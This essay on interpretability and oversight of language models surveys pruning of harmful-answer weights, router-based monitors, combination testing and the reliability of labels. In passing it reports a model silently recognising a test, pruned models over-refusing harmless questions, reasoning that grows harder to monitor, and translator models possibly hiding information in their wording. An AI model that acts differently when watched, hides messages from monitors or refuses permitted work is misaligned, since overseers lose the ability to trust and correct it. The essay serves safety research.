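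An overseer can examine a model's activations without naming its parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method that Šekrst and Geld criticise, in which one copy of a language model turns activations into English and a second copy turns the English back into activations. Training rewards accurate recovery of the original activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

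### Removing an ability

An overseer can remove weights without naming them, as long as removing them damages little besides the unwanted ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the ability to answer harmful requests in three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

They first jailbroke each model, meaning that they got round its training to refuse, and collected its answers to harmful requests. They then gave every weight a score:

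score = weight × slope

The slope is the rate at which the loss on the harmful answer changes as the weight increases. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.02 has a score of 0.5 × −0.02 = −0.01, so setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers also scored every weight on ordinary instructions and protected the weights that mattered most for those. They then set to zero the unprotected weights that contributed most to the harmful answers.

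This removed 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest model. The researchers then tried several kinds of jailbreak on new requests in five categories, including malware and hate speech. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving low scores to answers that complied but contained nothing usable. Scores fell sharply in all three models. The pruned models went back to refusing even when the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text.

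Two controls support the choice of weights. Removing random weights of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have the same effect. Removing the weights found with malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so the weights seem to contribute to harmful answers in general. The method doesn't work on every ability. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way but could not separate it from the rest of the model.

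As a side effect, the pruned models refused too often, including on harmless questions about financial advice. On general tests, their performance fell most in following instructions. The ability was much easier to separate in models that had gone through safety training. Across checkpoints of one OLMo model, pruning triggered refusals but did not otherwise impair harmful answers until developers had trained the model to prefer some answers over others. An overseer therefore can't assume that the method would work on a model that has had only its initial training.

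### What removal leaves behind

The experiment shows that the models needed these weights to give harmful answers in the usual way, but not that the weights contain the whole ability. The model collapsed when the researchers deleted everything except these weights.

Much of the underlying knowledge also survived. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what made them dangerous, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. In some cases, though, the retrained models produced text that looked like a harmful answer but lacked the substance. Removal therefore gives some protection against people who can only send prompts, but much less against people who can download the weights and retrain the model.

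A second route to the same answer could also survive pruning. The scores estimate what happens when one weight changes slightly and the others stay the same. If two weights carry the same signal and either is enough, both can score close to zero, and the search will leave both in the model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses scores of this kind to pick 1,000 weights, then removes them all at once without recalculating the scores. It discusses what the scores can miss when weights are removed together. Testing the pruned model catches some of these problems, but only for attacks someone has thought to try.

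Weights can matter for one kind of bad behaviour but not for another that sounds similar. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. They found a small set of weights whose removal before this training reduced the spread, although the model still learned to give bad medical advice. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not reduce the spread, though someone who had labelled those weights "harmful behaviour" might have expected it to.

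Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, suggest a coarser kind of removal. A children's app could leave out the experts that EMO uses for gambling or adult content, and a developer could restrict access to the ones it uses for biomedical knowledge. The tests of EMO show that a small group of experts can do a job without the others, but removing that group blocks the ability only if the remaining experts can't do the job.

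### Monitoring a running system

The EMO paper also proposes using the router as an alarm. If the model answers a mathematics question with experts that it normally uses for creative writing or low-quality web pages, the answer deserves a closer look. An overseer could do this without naming the experts, by recording which ones the model uses for thousands of ordinary mathematics answers and flagging any answer whose pattern is far from the usual one.

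The record would have to come from answers, because *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* found that expert use on a prompt doesn't reliably predict expert use on the answer. A monitor that predicted the answer's experts from the prompt would therefore raise many false alarms. That finding comes from a standard model. EMO's shared pools may make expert use easier to predict from the prompt, but the alarm is still only a proposal.

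Most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even when it works fairly well. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags half of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million answers, it flags 50 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 200 is real. Many of the false alarms would be harmless mixtures, such as a request for a poem about prime numbers. Names for the parts become useful here, because someone has to decide which flags to read first. The monitor would also miss harmful answers that come from the usual experts. Dangerous medical advice, for example, might well come from the same experts as good medical advice.

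Overseers already have a simpler way to monitor a model, by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Lindsey warns that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs monitors that rely on translating activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

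### Approving a new combination

Modular design encourages people to combine parts in new ways, but testing each part separately doesn't show what the parts do together. Suppose a model takes some unwanted action whenever a signal inside it exceeds 5, and three parts each add 2 to that signal. Each part alone gives 2 and each pair gives 4, so no test of a single part or pair triggers the action, but all three together give 6, which does.

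Testing every combination is out of the question. Each layer of EMO has 127 experts for its router to choose from, plus one that always runs. The number of ways to choose 32 of the 127 is

127! / (32! × 95!) ≈ 10³⁰.

A computer that had tested a billion combinations per second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a thousandth of those possible in a single layer. Two layers allow 10⁶⁰ combinations. Testing every pair in a layer is feasible, since there are only 8,001, but the example with the three parts shows what testing only pairs would miss.

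Testing a few thousand random groups of experts would be of limited help to an overseer, because users don't deploy random groups. They pick the experts that the router prefers for their task, and those groups are a tiny and unusual fraction of the total. Evidence about a part in one setting also may not apply in another, as researchers found when they put EMO's retrained experts back and when they combined the string-editing circuits.

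An overseer can approve a particular combination of parts without having names for them, by freezing the combination and testing it as if it were a new model. This is harder when a system selects its parts afresh for each task. For example, two EMO users with the same purpose could choose their experts with different example prompts and end up with different groups. A developer could instead offer a short list of tested groups, but this would sacrifice some of the flexibility that makes a modular model attractive. To approve untested combinations, the overseer would need a reason to believe that the parts don't interact in harmful ways, which requires an explanation of how they interact.

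### What passes between the parts

Parts inside one network are hard to oversee partly because they send each other vectors, which are lists of numbers that a person can't read directly. Further training can change what the numbers stand for, and overseers have no specification to check them against.

Separate models can work together by exchanging text, which an overseer can read, record or block. Limiting the possible messages can also make testing manageable. If one model can send another only "approve" or "reject", the overseer has just two messages to test for each case the second model handles. A vector sent instead could take a practically unlimited number of values.

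Text carries much less information than the vectors passed between a network's layers. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds up to 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17, so matching one vector would take almost 4,000 tokens. This is one reason not to put a text interface between every pair of layers. Readable messages also don't show the calculation that produced them, and models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning may leave more out.

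The activation translator of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes vectors in readable text, but the next layer still receives the original vector, including anything the description leaves out. In principle, one could instead pass on only the vector that the second copy reconstructs from the description. The text would then contain everything the next layer received, but the reconstruction is imperfect, so the model would probably perform worse. The two copies might also learn to hide information in the choice of words.

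### Plausible labels and known error rates

A wrong label can be worse than none, because an overseer who has no label knows that something is missing. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. An auditor who trusts a label like "deception" might conclude that a model is being honest because the feature is inactive. The evidence from GPT-2 XL suggests that this is risky, since even high-scoring labels covered only half of the cases in which their neurons were active.

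The usual reply is that partial knowledge still helps. In a 2025 interview, as Wiblin summarises it, Nanda argued that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to get by if other techniques fill in the gaps. Taken literally, those figures mean that a concept goes unnoticed 19% of the time on average. If a second, independent method misses 20% of cases, the two together miss about 4%. They will miss more if they tend to fail on the same cases, which is likely if both rely on the same activations.

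The reply also depends on knowing the error rate, which lets an overseer decide how much further checking a label needs. If each label is right 90% of the time and an explanation uses ten of them, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. But researchers measure error rates on ordinary text, while a safety case is usually about rare situations or a model that may be trying to avoid detection. A label with a 10% error rate on web pages could have a much higher one in those cases. Using labels to choose which parts to investigate is safer than using them to conclude that a part is harmless.

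### Whether to keep trying for a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks completely by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued for this goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he hoped for something like an MRI scan of a model's inner workings. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team mainly works on monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

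Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety, with progress measured by experiments. This approach suits much of what an overseer needs for removal and monitoring, because experiments can show that a method is useful for those tasks without anyone knowing exactly how the model works.

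One argument for continuing to pursue full reverse engineering is that people can almost never predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes this argument, citing Newton and Darwin. On this view, a team that chooses projects by their expected usefulness will avoid the most important work. The argument is hard to test because it also applies to all the open-ended research that produced nothing useful.

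Understanding a network's parts may be easier than people thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated jobs. The image neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, so it may detect pointed shapes. If this holds generally, researchers can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first.

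The estimate is preliminary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the number depends on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but *I Can See Everything* (2026) points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the same model. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda objects that the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning.

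Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had an accurate name. A list of what each neuron responds to would be a good start on a full explanation, but an overseer would still have to work out what the neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times article's deliberately absurd example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. An overseer faces the same problem when approving a new combination of experts.
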